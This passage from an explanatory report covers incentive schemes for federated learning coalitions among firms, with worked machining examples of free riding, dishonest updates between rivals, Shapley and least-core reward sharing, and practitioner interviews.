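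An agreement that each firm prepare 31.6 records would not hold without enforcement. If nine of the ten firms kept to it, the tenth could cut its loss from 63 to 35 by preparing none.

The firms also need not split the 100 records equally. If one firm prepared all 100, it would lose 200, the same as it would alone, and would leave if membership cost anything. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove that when firms have different costs per record, only the firm with the lowest cost contributes. If one of the ten could prepare a record for 0.81, it would prepare 111, and the others would add nothing because they would stop once the total reached 100.

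Firms can also run out of records or value accuracy differently. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) finds that members then fall into at most three groups: some contribute all their data, at most one contributes part of its data, and the rest contribute nothing. Suppose three firms have 120 records each and want the model to learn from 200, 150 and 100 records in total. The first contributes all 120, the second adds 30 to reach 150, and the third contributes nothing because the model already has more than the 100 records it wanted.

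Plain sharing also fails when a model is too expensive for any one firm to train. Suppose each of the ten firms could manage without a model by replacing spindles on a fixed schedule, at a loss of 150 a year. Training one on its own would cost even the firm with the cheaper records 180, so it would not do it. It would not train one in the coalition either, because it would be the only contributor. Yet if the firms shared the work, every firm's loss would fall to about 63.

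### What a record costs in a factory

Sensors record vibration and motor current whether or not a firm belongs to a coalition, and training a small model uses little electricity. The main burdens of contributing a record are often labelling it and the secrets that sharing it may expose. Karimireddy and colleagues allow for both labelling time and privacy risk in the cost per record, whereas Zhang and colleagues count mainly computing.

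The expense of labelling data and the risk of exposing it encourage different kinds of free riding. A firm that wants to save on labelling labels fewer records. A firm that fears exposure may label 100 records, contribute ten and fine-tune its own copy of the shared model on the other 90. Paying for labelling would not make the second firm contribute more, but better privacy protection might.

The ten machining firms can decide whether to investigate a spindle failure properly and whether to tell the coalition about it, but not how many spindles fail. The calculation fits tool wear better, because a firm can always get more data by measuring another tool.

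### Members that want a model that is good enough

*One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each member has a target, such as 95 per cent accuracy on its own data, and wants to reach it by contributing as few records as possible. The paper defines two kinds of acceptable arrangement. In a stable equilibrium, no member could contribute less and still reach its target. In an envy-free equilibrium, no member could swap contributions with someone who contributes less and still reach its target.

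An envy-free arrangement always exists, since everyone can contribute as much as the member with the heaviest burden. But this may be wasteful, and members may be able to cut back without missing their targets. A stable equilibrium exists if members can adjust their contributions in small steps, their own data always help them, and a small change by one member never makes a sudden difference to another.

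Even the best stable equilibrium can require far more records than necessary. Blum and colleagues describe a group in which one firm's data overlap with every other firm's, while the other firms have nothing else in common. A workshop that machines a little of every material might be in this position. With 100 firms, the group needs the fewest records if this workshop supplies around ten. But the workshop reaches its own target as soon as anyone else contributes, so it has no reason to supply that many. The others then have to supply around 100 between them.

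The waste disappears in some cases where firms depend mainly on their own data. Suppose ten firms each need the equivalent of 100 of their own records, and another firm's record is worth 5 per cent of one of their own. Each firm contributes 69 records, because the other nine firms' 621 records are worth only 31 of its own. No firm can contribute less without missing its target, and the total of 690 is the lowest that meets every target. Differences between firms make the shared model less useful, but they can also discourage free riding.

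An experiment by the same researchers suggests that ordinary training can let members hold back much of their data and still benefit. They gave four simulated members 1,600 images of handwritten letters each and set a target of 70 per cent accuracy. With federated averaging, the ordinary method, a member that used only a quarter of its images still had a 94 per cent chance of reaching the target by the tenth pass. No member training alone reached it even with half its images. Holding back was much riskier with a method that repeatedly shifts the work towards members still below their targets. A member that used a quarter of its images then succeeded only 45 per cent of the time.

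### When it matters whose records they are

In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) study members whose data are not interchangeable. In one experiment, they kept the total number of handwriting samples fixed and varied how many came from each of two writers. The model recognized a writer's characters better when more of the samples came from that writer.

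With such data, there may be no set of contributions that every firm is content to keep. The following example restates the proof using three machining firms and gives the share of each firm's jobs in each material.

| | Aluminium | Steel | Titanium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |
| Firm B | – | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Firm C | 2/3 | – | 1/3 |

Suppose the model works only for materials in its training data, and each firm is satisfied with a one-in-three chance that it works for the firm's main material. (The target is low to keep the example small.) A firm then needs only one record, either from a randomly chosen job of its own or from the firm that cuts its main material as a sideline, so B's record is enough for A, C's is enough for B, and A's is enough for C.

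If A and B both contribute, A can stop, because B's record is enough for A. That leaves C without a usable model, so C contributes. B can then stop, but A no longer has enough, so A contributes again and C stops. B then has to contribute again, and the cycle starts over.

There is always an equilibrium if firms may decide at random. If a record costs a fifth of what the model is worth, each firm contributes with a probability of 80 per cent. On average, each then does no better than by training alone, even though any two records would have been enough for all three firms. Companies are unlikely to decide at random, so a contract that named two contributors and made the third firm pay towards their costs would be more sensible.

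In other cases a good equilibrium exists, but the firms may end up in a bad one. Suppose 98 per cent of one firm's jobs are aluminium and 2 per cent are titanium, and the other firm has the reverse. Both need a model that handles both materials. If each firm contributes one record, there is a 96 per cent chance that the two records cover both materials. If only one firm contributes, it needs 160 records for the same chance. Both arrangements are equilibria. In the second, the contributor cannot cut back and the free rider has no reason to help.

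Even the best equilibrium can require more data than necessary. Procaccia and colleagues construct a case in which a few of Bob's records would tell Alice whether she has to worry about any of a long list of problems. Bob never contributes, because any plausible model is already accurate enough for him, so Alice has to check the problems one by one. As the accuracy target becomes stricter, the ratio of the data used in the best equilibrium to the minimum needed grows without limit. It grows slowly, with each tenfold cut in the permitted error adding about the same amount to the ratio.

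One proposed remedy is a coordinator that decides how many records each firm must supply and refunds the cost of supplying them. Because the refund covers the cost of any extra records, a firm has no reason to misdescribe its data to be asked for fewer. Outside money or fixed member fees must fund the refunds, and a firm's fee must not depend on what it reports. The coordinator must also know what a record costs. Finding the cheapest set of contributions is computationally hard, and in tests on handwriting data, a faster approximate method required 1.7 to 4.2 times as many samples as necessary.

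### Tying accuracy to contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues avoid payments by giving weaker models to members that contribute less. Their rule works as follows for one of the ten firms in the first example:

1. The coordinator calculates how many records the firm would prepare alone, which is 100. Up to that number, the firm gets a model no better than its own records would produce.
2. For every record beyond 100, the coordinator improves the firm's model by slightly more than the record costs. A firm with 150 records gets a model whose mistakes cost it just under 50, even if the coalition has a better one.
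3. The improvement stops when the firm's model is as good as the full shared model.

Each extra record is now worth slightly more to a firm than it costs, so every firm continues to the third step. Each firm reaches that step at about 195 records, when the coalition has 1,949 in total and mistakes cost each firm only 5. Every firm receives the full model, and the coordinator never has to hand out a weaker one.

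However, each firm now loses 195 + 5 = 200, exactly as much as it did alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always happens under their rule when costs are known, because the whole gain from cooperation goes into collecting more data. That might suit a government that wants makers of self-driving cars to pool safety data, which is their example. Manufacturers that set up a coalition for their own benefit should require less data. If the ten firms gave the model only to those that supplied 32 records, each would lose about 63. They could require at most 195 records before a firm would rather train alone.

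Both rules require the coordinator to check how many records each firm used and whether they are genuine, since a firm could copy old records or invent new ones. Secure hardware can prove that a firm ran the agreed training program, but not that the vibration readings came from a real spindle. To verify the readings, the coordinator would have to compare a sample of records with repair reports or invoices for replacement parts.

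Under the data-maximising rule, the coordinator must also know what a record costs each firm, because firms with higher costs get more improvement per record. If one firm claimed that a record cost it 4 instead of 1, while the other nine supplied 195 each, it would receive the full model after about 99 records and lose 104 instead of 200. For cases where the coordinator cannot verify costs, Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving firms that report high costs less than the full model, so that firms with low costs have no reason to overstate them. Firms with low costs may still keep some extra gain, and the coalition collects less data.

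Federated learning makes these rules harder to apply. Members normally download the latest shared model in every round, so a coordinator that withheld only the final version would deprive them of very little. Sending some members a weaker version throughout training would make their updates less useful, because averaging works best when everyone starts from the same parameters. The coordinator also needs each firm's record count, which competing firms may want to keep private. An independent auditor could check the counts and tell the coordinator only whether each firm had met its minimum.

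### Misleading updates between rivals

Some members prepare too few records out of laziness, and those that compete with other members may have a reason to send false information. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that benefit when their own model is accurate and when their competitors' models have errors.

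Suppose ten competitors want to know how long a cutting tool lasts, and each has measured an average of 60 minutes. Firm A reports 70, so the shared average becomes 61. Firm A subtracts the minute it added and gets the right answer, while the other nine plan for 61. In practice, a cheating firm would vary the size and direction of its false reports so that the others could not correct for them.

Lying has no downside for A in this example, and a bigger lie does more damage. The other firms can protect themselves by giving more weight to their own measurements, but as long as they give any weight to the shared average, A gains by distorting it more. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as a result, no Nash equilibrium exists in which all distortions stay within finite limits.

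In practice, a firm that reported absurd values would soon attract attention. The researchers also consider random distortions of limited size. If ten firms could distort their reports by about as much as honest averages typically miss the true value, each would distort as much as it could. Sharing would still cut each firm's mean squared error by 82 per cent compared with working alone, against 90 per cent if everyone were honest. So a coalition with basic checks can still be useful to its members despite some dishonesty.

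The researchers' main remedy is to charge firms for sending unusual updates. Each firm pays a fixed rate C times the squared distance between its update and the average of all updates. The coordinator divides each firm's payment equally among the others.

In the example, A's report is 9 minutes from the average of 61, so A pays 81C. Each of the others is 1 minute away and pays C, of which A receives a ninth. A therefore pays 80C in total after these refunds. Its lie raises its rivals' squared error by 1. If that is worth €1 to A, lying stops paying once C is above 1/80 of a euro, or 1.25 cents. For N firms, the condition is

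```
C > 1 / ((N − 1)² − 1)
```

in euros, if each unit of rivals' squared error is worth €1. Three firms need a rate of more than 33 cents. With only two, no rate works, because both are always equally far from their average and the payments cancel out.

When C is high enough, honesty is a Nash equilibrium. An honest firm may pay in some years and receive money in others, but its payments average zero over time. A firm will also want to take part only if it cares enough about its own accuracy. In a coalition of ten, its own error must matter to it at least 12 per cent as much as its rivals' average error does.

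Dorner and colleagues extend the rule to models that train over many rounds by charging for unusual updates in each round. Under stricter assumptions, a high enough charge keeps distortions as small as the coordinator wants. They also tested the rule on handwritten characters and on tweets, with a third of participants adding noise to their updates. With a high enough charge, these participants did best by adding almost no noise. Taking the median of the updates instead of the average did not solve the problem by itself, because participants could do as much damage by adding more noise.

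A version without payments sends noisier results to firms whose updates look suspicious. It works only if every firm intends to make at least some use of the shared result. Otherwise, a firm that cared only about harming its rivals could send nonsense and rely on its own data, so the noise wouldn't affect it. Dorner and colleagues originally missed this condition. They found the mistake when they used a language model to help turn their proofs into a form that a computer could check.

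The charges also penalise firms that are honest but unusual. If nine firms cut aluminium and one cuts titanium, the titanium firm's updates will regularly be far from the average, so the firm will keep paying the others. It may leave, even though the coalition cannot get its records elsewhere. The rule assumes that no firm knows beforehand that its data are unusual, so it suits firms with similar machines and materials. A large enough group of firms could also cheat together, because their false updates would shift the average towards them.

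The charges also don't prevent free riding. A member that prepared no records but guessed the average update well would pay less than an honest firm with noisy data, and might make money. Dorner and colleagues exclude such guesses by assumption, but in later training rounds a member could base its guess on how the model changed in earlier ones. A coalition of rivals would therefore need to check records as well as updates. It also could not use ordinary secure aggregation, which prevents the coordinator from measuring how far each update is from the average.

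### Repeated training and the threat of expulsion

Members that expect to train together again have more to lose by cheating. Zhang and colleagues model companies that retrain repeatedly as their data change, without knowing when the training will end. The companies agree to contribute more than each would choose for itself, and they punish any member that breaks the agreement. In simulations, the best such agreement reduced the number of free riders by up to 99.3 per cent and increased the amount of training data by up to 82.3 per cent.

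In the ten-firm example, a firm that keeps to the joint optimum loses 63.2 in each period. If it prepares nothing for one period, it saves 28.1. To deter this, the other firms could threaten to stop cooperating, in which case everyone would go back to preparing ten records and losing 110 a period. Or they could threaten to expel the cheat, which would then lose 200 a period alone.

Let δ be the weight a firm gives to the next period relative to this one. It is lower if the firm is impatient or thinks the coalition may end. Expulsion deters cheating if

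```
28.1 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (200 − 63.2)
```

or when δ is at least 0.17. Going back to ten records each requires a δ of at least 0.38 and also hurts the nine honest firms. A one-period suspension would be enough if δ were at least 0.21, and the coalition would then get the member's records back. With punishments this strong, most firms that plan more than a year ahead should cooperate.

The calculation assumes that the other members notice cheating at once. If they take four periods to discover it, the firm saves 28.1 in each of those periods before it loses anything, and δ has to be at least 0.64. Zhang and colleagues assume that the coordinator can verify contributions and that every member knows what the others contributed. They leave hidden contributions to later research.

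A known end date also weakens the threat of punishment. Nobody can punish cheating in the last period, so members have no reason to cooperate then. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a single period has only one equilibrium, so what members do in the second-to-last period can't change what happens in the last. They therefore cheat in the second-to-last period too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier one. A contract that renews automatically unless a member gives notice avoids a fixed end date, but a firm that has decided to leave can still stop contributing before giving notice.

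Expulsion also deters a firm only if it needs the next model. A demand forecasting model goes out of date within months, so an expelled firm is soon worse off. But a model of bearing failures may stay useful for years, so a firm that keeps its copy loses much less, unless the coalition offers something else that members continue to need, such as technical support.

The ten machining firms would find cheating especially hard to detect. If failures occur at random, a firm that averages one spindle failure a year will have none in about 37 per cent of years, so a year without a reported failure is poor evidence of free riding. An honest firm would go three years without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time. The coalition could act sooner if the spindle supplier told an auditor how many replacements each firm had bought, because the auditor could then question a firm that had bought three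 spindles but reported no failures.

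## How can members be rewarded for what they contribute?

A coalition that can check what its members contributed still has to decide what each contribution is worth. Paying by the number of records is simple, but ten records of failed spindles may improve a model more than ten thousand from healthy ones. The coalition could instead reward each firm according to how much worse the model gets when that firm leaves, but this fails when firms hold similar records. If either of two firms could supply everything the model needs, losing one doesn't make the model worse, so neither gets any credit.

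### The Shapley value

The Shapley value credits each firm with the value it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible joining order. Suppose that firms A, B and C each create nothing alone. A and B together create a value of 6, A and C create 4, B and C create 2, and all three create 9. The firms add the following amounts in each joining order.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
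|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The averages are the firms' Shapley values, and they always add up to the total, here 9. This division is core-stable because no pair would do better by leaving. A and B together get 7 but could create only 6 on their own. For A and C the figures are 6 and 4, and for B and C they are 5 and 2.

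Each firm saves money in its own plant, so the total of 9 is not in a shared pot that they can divide. Suppose the shared model saves A 1, B 3 and C 5. C then has to pay A 3, while B neither pays nor receives anything. A has the most useful records but little use for the model, so without the payment it would have little reason to supply them.

Shapley values are not always stable. If A and B could create 8 as a pair instead of 6, the shares would be 4.33 for A, 3.33 for B and 1.33 for C. A and B would then get 7.67 together, less than the 8 they could create by leaving.

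Members can also game the rule. Suppose firms X and Y hold equally good records, and either set produces a model worth 6 in total. Each firm gets 3. If X enrols its two plants as separate members with copies of the same records, the three interchangeable members get 2 each, so X gets 4.

### The cost of measuring contributions

An exact calculation requires training a model for every possible group of firms. Ten firms can form 1,023 groups, so if training one model takes ten minutes, training them all takes about a week. Twenty firms can form more than a million groups, and training all of those models would take about twenty years.

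One approximation draws joining orders at random and averages each firm's contribution over them. With twenty firms, a hundred orders require at most about 1,900 models, or 13 days of training. Another approximation avoids retraining. The coordinator keeps the updates that members upload in each round and averages them in different combinations to estimate what each group would have produced. This is fast, but members start each round with the full coalition's model, so the estimate can differ from what a group would have achieved by itself. The coordinator also has to see individual updates, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation. A third method needs even less computation because it trains and tests no extra models. It gives a firm more credit the more closely its update's direction matches that of the combined update, so a firm with rare but valuable data may score badly.

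The scores can also be volatile, a problem that *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) examines. The ten machining firms would have this problem. If they held back ten of their forty spindle failures for testing, the share of failures caught could change only in steps of ten percentage points, so one lucky prediction could decide which firm paid which.

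### The least core

The least core puts stability before fairness. Each group gains some amount by staying in the coalition, and the least core is the division that makes the smallest of these gains as large as possible. In the first example, A and B have the least reason to stay under the Shapley value, because together they get 7 and could create 6 on their own. The least core cuts C's share from 2 to 1.5, so A and B get 7.5. The pair and C then each gain 1.5 by staying.

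The least core does not determine how A and B divide their 7.5. It allows A any share between 4 and 5.5, so the firms need another rule or a negotiation. If A and B could create 8 as a pair, C would receive only 0.5 under the least core, but the coalition would stay together.

Sometimes no division gives every group at least as much as it could create on its own. Suppose that A and B could create 8, A and C 7, and B and C 6, while all three together still create 9. The least core gives A 4, B 3 and C 2, which leaves each pair 1 short of what it could create by leaving. An exit fee of 1 for any departing pair would cancel that gain.

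*Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the least core without training a model for every possible group of members. The coordinator starts with one member and adds others one at a time. It stops enlarging a group when the latest member contributes less than a set amount, or when the group does nearly as well as the full coalition. It then calculates the shares from the groups it has tested.

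With sixteen simulated members, this reduced the number of models from 65,534 to 97, or to 71 with looser limits. The researchers created the sixteen by splitting each of four organisations into four equal parts, which probably made the task easier, since parts of one organisation add little to one another. It is also unclear how close the shares came to the exact ones, because checking would have required all 65,534 models. The shortcut could miss a firm that adds little to any pair but a lot to a larger group.

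The original four organisations were a cloud provider, an online shop, a university and a bank. Together they trained a model to detect attacks on their networks. Dividing rewards by the amount of data would have given the cloud provider 48 per cent. The least core gave the university more than it would have got under a rule based only on the damage from its departure. Ni and colleagues explain that the university and the cloud provider could threaten to leave together, since their joint model scored 0.70, against 0.46 and 0.49 for their separate models. But the experiment treats these scores as profits, so the two would have earned more by leaving separately, with a combined profit of 0.94, than by leaving as a pair.

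The same difficulty was worse in a second experiment on predicting heart disease. Three simulated organisations held different facts about the same patients, and profit was proportional to the share of patients with heart disease that the model identified.

| Member | Profit alone | Least core share | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics unit (age and sex) | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| General clinic | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
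| Cardiology department | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The least core gives more to the cardiology department, whose data matter most, and less to the demographics unit. Yet under both rules, every member gets far less than it could earn alone, because the experiment counts a group's profit from its model only once, as if the three organisations sold a single diagnosis service. If each used the shared model for its own patients, the total would be 2.57 instead of 0.86. Manufacturers are in this better position because ten firms can all run the same model on their own spindles. Ni and colleagues argue that some dissatisfaction is acceptable where cooperation is essential, as in emergency communications, but a dissatisfied machining firm would leave.

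### Payments that match contributions

*You Get What You Give* (Murhekar, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the Shapley value into a payment scheme. Each firm receives its Shapley share minus what the model is already worth to it, as when C paid A in the example. The researchers call this reciprocal fairness because each firm gets out as much as it puts in. The payments add up to zero, so the coalition needs no outside money. Firms choose how much data to supply, knowing that their payments depend on it, and the scheme has a Nash equilibrium under mild conditions.

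Shapley value payments stop free riding, but they may lead firms to contribute too much data. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions about costs and accuracy, at least one firm always supplies more data than is best for the group. The proof leaves out cases in which a firm supplies none or all of its data. The Shapley value averages a firm's contribution over all joining orders, including those in which the firm joins early and its records are more valuable because there are few others, so the firm gets credit for helping small coalitions that never existed.

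The ten firms from the free-riding example show how large the effect can be. Preparing a record still costs 1, but mistakes by a model trained on N records now cost each firm 10,000/(N + 1), which keeps the loss finite when there are no records.

| | Records per firm | Loss from mistakes | Total loss per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm alone | 99 | 100 | 199 |
| Sharing without payments | 10 | 100 | 110 |
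| Sharing with Shapley payments | 124 | 8 | 132 |
| Joint optimum | 32 | 32 | 63 |

With Shapley payments, the model is excellent, but each firm prepares more records than it would alone and ends up worse off than with no payments. Since the firms are identical, no money changes hands. Each firm keeps preparing that many records because it would have to pay the others if it prepared fewer. The steep learning curve in this example exaggerates the problem. In simulations by Alkarmi and colleagues, the loss of total benefit was small when extra data improved accuracy only a little.

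When firms' data differ, the scheme can also leave a firm worse off than it would be alone. The value it assigns to a group's records includes their value to firms outside the group. Suppose a model for a titanium firm would be worth 5 to that firm if trained on its own records, 5 if trained on another firm's, and 6 if trained on both. The titanium firm's records are of almost no use to the other firm. The Shapley value splits the 6 equally, so the titanium firm pays 3 for an improvement of 1 and is left with 3, compared with 5 alone. Counting only what a group's own members would earn avoids this and reduces the payment to 0.5.

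Alkarmi and colleagues compare Shapley payments with an older idea from the economics of public goods, which they call the externality mechanism. It refunds each firm's cost of supplying data and charges each firm for all the data it benefits from, at a price per record equal to what one more record would be worth to that firm. In the ten-firm example, this price is 0.1 at the joint optimum of 315 records, so each firm pays about 32 and gets about 32 back. If one firm could not prepare any records, each of the other nine would prepare 35 and receive a net payment of 3.5, and the tenth would pay about 32. Every firm would still have a total loss of 63.

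This mechanism produces the best total outcome, and under the researchers' assumptions no firm does worse than it would alone, as long as nobody's data harm anyone else's model. If a firm's data do more harm than good to the others, the charge makes it better off leaving. Shapley payments, by contrast, can keep a mildly harmful member if the others' data also harm that member, because the payments compensate it.

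The externality mechanism does not guarantee reciprocity. In one simulated group of three members whose data differed in usefulness, one received 39 per cent more than its Shapley share and another 20 per cent less. The mechanism is also awkward to run, because every firm must propose how much data each member should supply and at what price, and the rules then combine these proposals so that no firm can influence its own prices. At least three firms must benefit from each firm's data. Alkarmi and colleagues leave a practical procedure for reaching the equilibrium to later research.

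### Better models for larger contributors

A coalition can reward members without paying them by giving larger contributors better models, the same method described earlier for preventing free riding. Kong, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Incentivizing Federated Learning*, argue that money is often an obstacle because participants want a model and cannot easily put a price on it. In each round of their scheme, the coordinator tests and ranks all uploaded models. It then averages each member's model with all lower-ranked models and returns the result to that member.

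Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 records, and more records always make a better model. The top firm gets a model based on all 100 records, the second gets 60, the third gets 30, and the smallest gets only its own 10. If the third firm added 11 records, it would overtake the second, and its model would draw on 71 records. If it added only nine, its model would draw on 39. A firm therefore has a strong incentive to add records only when it is close to moving up a rank.

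Kong and colleagues prove that all members will contribute everything they have if their access to others' data rises steeply enough with the quality of their contributions. Members do not have to report how many records they used, so they cannot lie about it. But the coordinator needs test data that represent all members' work. If the test data come mostly from aluminium work, a titanium firm with excellent records will rank near the bottom. The smallest firm also gains nothing from membership, so it would not join, and the next smallest would then be in the same position.

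*Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) varies model quality more smoothly. It trains one neural network that also works when parts of it are missing, then gives each member a narrower or wider version according to its contribution. Quality doesn't jump between ranks, and all members can train the same network. Another version of the method starts limiting members' models during training.

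Rewarding firms with models has a basic weakness, because no firm can receive more than the full model. In the first example, A's contribution was worth 4, but the full model was worth only 1 to A. To keep rewards in the proportion of 4 to 3 to 2, the coalition would have to limit B to a model worth 0.75 and C to one worth 0.5. The three firms would then gain 2.25 in total, instead of the 9 they would gain with payments, which only move value between firms. Accepting this loss makes more sense among competitors, who may want differences in quality anyway to avoid a price war.

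### The same percentage gain for every firm

Colin-Mourre and colleagues propose a contract that also gives firms different models, but to protect the firms' market positions rather than to reward contributions. They assume that a customer first chooses a firm and then decides whether to accept its offer. A firm with more records makes better offers, so it attracts more customers and sells to a higher proportion of them. Each firm's market share depends on how its success rate, the chance that a visiting customer buys, compares with the other firms' rates.

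The contract raises every firm's success rate by the same factor:

```
new rate = old rate × (rate with all records / largest firm's old rate)
```

The largest firm receives everyone's records. Each of the others receives just enough to improve by the same percentage. Because all the rates rise in proportion, the firms' market shares stay in the same proportion.

Suppose three firms have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 records. Suppose also that a firm with n records has a success rate of n/(n + 1,000) and that the firms' market shares are proportional to their success rates.

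| | Largest firm | Middle firm | Smallest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own records | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Records received | 5,000 | 1,500 | 667 |
| Success rate before | 83.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Success rate after | 90.9% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| Market share before and after | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Change in profit, contract | +9% | +9% | +9% |
| Change in profit, full sharing | −2% | +21% | +53% |

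Full sharing would raise total profit by more than twice as much as the contract, but the largest firm would refuse it, while every firm has a reason to sign the contract. The firms need to agree only on how success improves with data. They can disagree about how strongly customers react to quality because that does not change how many records each firm receives.

The contract makes it unprofitable for firms to hide some of their data to weaken rivals while using the hidden records themselves. If the smallest firm declared only 1,000 of its 2,000 records, it would receive 174 records instead of 667. Its rivals' models would get slightly worse, but its own would get worse by more, and its profit would be 9 per cent lower than if it had been honest. If the largest firm declared only 4,000 of its records, it would still receive all of the others' data, but the contract would set a higher rate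 of improvement for everyone. The middle firm would end up with 5,400 records instead of 4,500, and the largest firm's profit would fall by 2 per cent.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that a firm never gains by under-declaring if each additional record helps less than the one before. They tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, using a model to predict which of 100 groups of similar hotels a customer would book. They divided 20,000 bookings among two to ten simulated firms and counted a prediction as successful if the booked group was among the model's top one, three or five guesses.

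Every firm's profit rose by 8 per cent in the least favourable case, with two very unequal firms and an easy task, and by up to 68 per cent with many firms of similar size and a hard task. Gains grew with the number of firms, but mainly because the same 20,000 bookings were split among more of them, leaving each with less data of its own. The learning curves did not quite meet the condition in the proof, so under-declaring sometimes paid, though never by more than 0.04 per cent for a single firm or 1.4 per cent when two firms did it at once. The bookings are real, but the market shares and profits come from the researchers' formula.

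The contract's assumptions make it hard to apply in manufacturing. It treats all records as the same kind and equally useful, so a firm with records of rare titanium failures would get no extra credit for them. It also leaves out price competition, which suits a hotel site, where hotels set the prices, better than a workshop that bids for jobs.

The contract also requires firms to share the records themselves, which federated learning tries to avoid. Each firm sends a copy of its declared records to a trusted central pool, which passes on the right number to each firm. Because firms must hand over whatever they declare, they cannot claim records they do not have. A federated version would need an auditor to check the counts, and a separate training run for each firm on a different selection of records. Competition authorities might also be suspicious of an agreement meant to keep rivals'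 market shares in fixed proportions.

### Payments between rivals

Two papers from Trinity College Dublin attach payments directly to competition. In both, members can generate synthetic data to improve the shared model, but their effort also helps rivals. In the 2026 paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, each pair of firms settles up after every training round:

```
payment = rate × strength of rivalry × difference in error
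```

The firm with the higher error pays the firm with the lower one. Suppose the rate is €100,000 per unit of error and the strength of rivalry is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the firms' errors are 0.30 and 0.20, the payment is €5,000. The scheme needs no outside money because the payment goes from one firm to the other.

The rate may not exceed what any firm earns from each unit of difference in contributions, because a firm that had to pay more than it gained from a rival's effort would leave. Payments therefore usually make up for only part of the competitive harm. If a rival earns €300 from each unit of a firm's effort and the rate is €90, the firm recovers 30 per cent of its loss.

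Nguyen and colleagues simulated ten organisations with three collections of photographs. Raising the rate from 10 to 200 increased the amount of synthetic data by 107, 91 and 33 per cent, with the smallest increase on the hardest collection. The coalition's total benefit also rose. At the low rate, members achieved 45 to 80 per cent of the improvement they would have achieved without competition, and at the high rate 81 to 94 per cent. But on the easiest collection, the organisations with the least and the most data of their own each gained less than 0.3 per cent from the higher rate.

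*A Coopetitive-Compatible Data Generation Framework for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Pham, 2025) found that stronger competition led members to generate more synthetic data, whereas the 2026 paper found that it led them to generate less. Total benefit in the 2025 simulations was 23 to 50 per cent higher than with ordinary federated learning, with the largest gain where members' data differed most. It was also higher than in a version without competition, which is hard to believe. The 2026 paper rewrote the formulas for competition and payments, and the version without competition then had the highest total benefit, as one would expect. Since a change of formula could reverse the result, neither paper is good evidence of how real companies would respond.

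The 2026 formula also rewards having data more than making an effort. A firm with many original records has a low error and can receive payments even if it generates almost nothing. Small firms usually pay their larger rivals. The coordinator calculates each firm's error from its number of records, so a firm would be paid for exaggerating that number. Firms that do not compete pay each other nothing, however much one helps the other.

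### Choosing a scheme

The schemes need different information and favour different firms.

| Scheme | What the coordinator must know | Whom members must trust | Does money change hands? | Small firms and newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley payments | The value of the model each group could train | Whoever tests the models | Yes | Get the full model, but may pay more than they gain |
| Least core | The same, at least for the most important groups | Whoever tests the models and selects the groups | Yes | Get little if the others can do without them |
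| Externality mechanism | What records cost, and what one more is worth to each firm | Whoever checks that firms supply the records | Yes | Can pay instead of contributing |
| Better models for larger contributors | How well each upload performs on common test data | Whoever holds the test data | No | Get the weakest models |
| Equal-gain contract | Record counts and the learning curve | The central data pool | No | Gain the same percentage, but stay behind |
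| Payments between rivals | Each firm's error, and how strongly each pair competes | Whoever calculates and collects the payments | Yes | Usually pay larger rivals |

Payments are better when a firm has valuable data but little use for the model. They also let a newcomer without records pay to join. Weaker models suit firms that are short of cash, but they do the greatest harm to the small firms that need a good model most. A newcomer with no records would gain nothing from the equal-gain contract, because it would have no success rate to improve.

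In all of these schemes, somebody has to evaluate contributions. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) distinguishes systems in which a central server does this from those in which members check one another's updates and record the results on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member controls. The second kind has no central point of failure, but it is more complicated to build, and members may have to pay a fee for every transaction. Ten companies that already have a contract and a coordinator would probably do better to hire an auditor than to use a blockchain.

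For the machining firms, a simple pool could achieve much of what the externality mechanism does. Each firm would pay in €5,000 a year, and the coordinator would divide the money equally among the spindle failures that members had properly investigated. With ten such failures a year, a firm would receive €5,000 for each of its own, which matches the yearly labelling cost in the earlier example. A firm with two failures would come out €5,000 ahead, and a firm with none would pay €5,000 for what it learned from the others. An eleventh firm that contributed no failures would raise the payment to €5,500 per failure, giving the existing members a small reason to let it in.

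## What has happened when firms have tried it?

Federated coalitions rarely use the reward schemes that researchers have designed for them. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people who work on federated learning between organisations and heard of only one real project that had estimated members' contributions. In that project, a group of academics made the estimates on a system separate from the members' network.

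Most projects follow a simpler rule, under which everyone contributes roughly the same amount and gets the full model. Coalitions therefore tend to form among organisations of similar size. Interviewees explained that the members with the least or worst data gain most from a shared model, which seems unfair to the others. When interviewees worried about differences between members' data, they often meant differences in amount, while researchers mostly study differences in kind.

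### Who the interviewees were

The interviews took place between May and September 2025 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each.

| Field | Data owners | Platform companies | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care, including drug discovery | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Finance | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Several fields | 0 | 4 | 1 |
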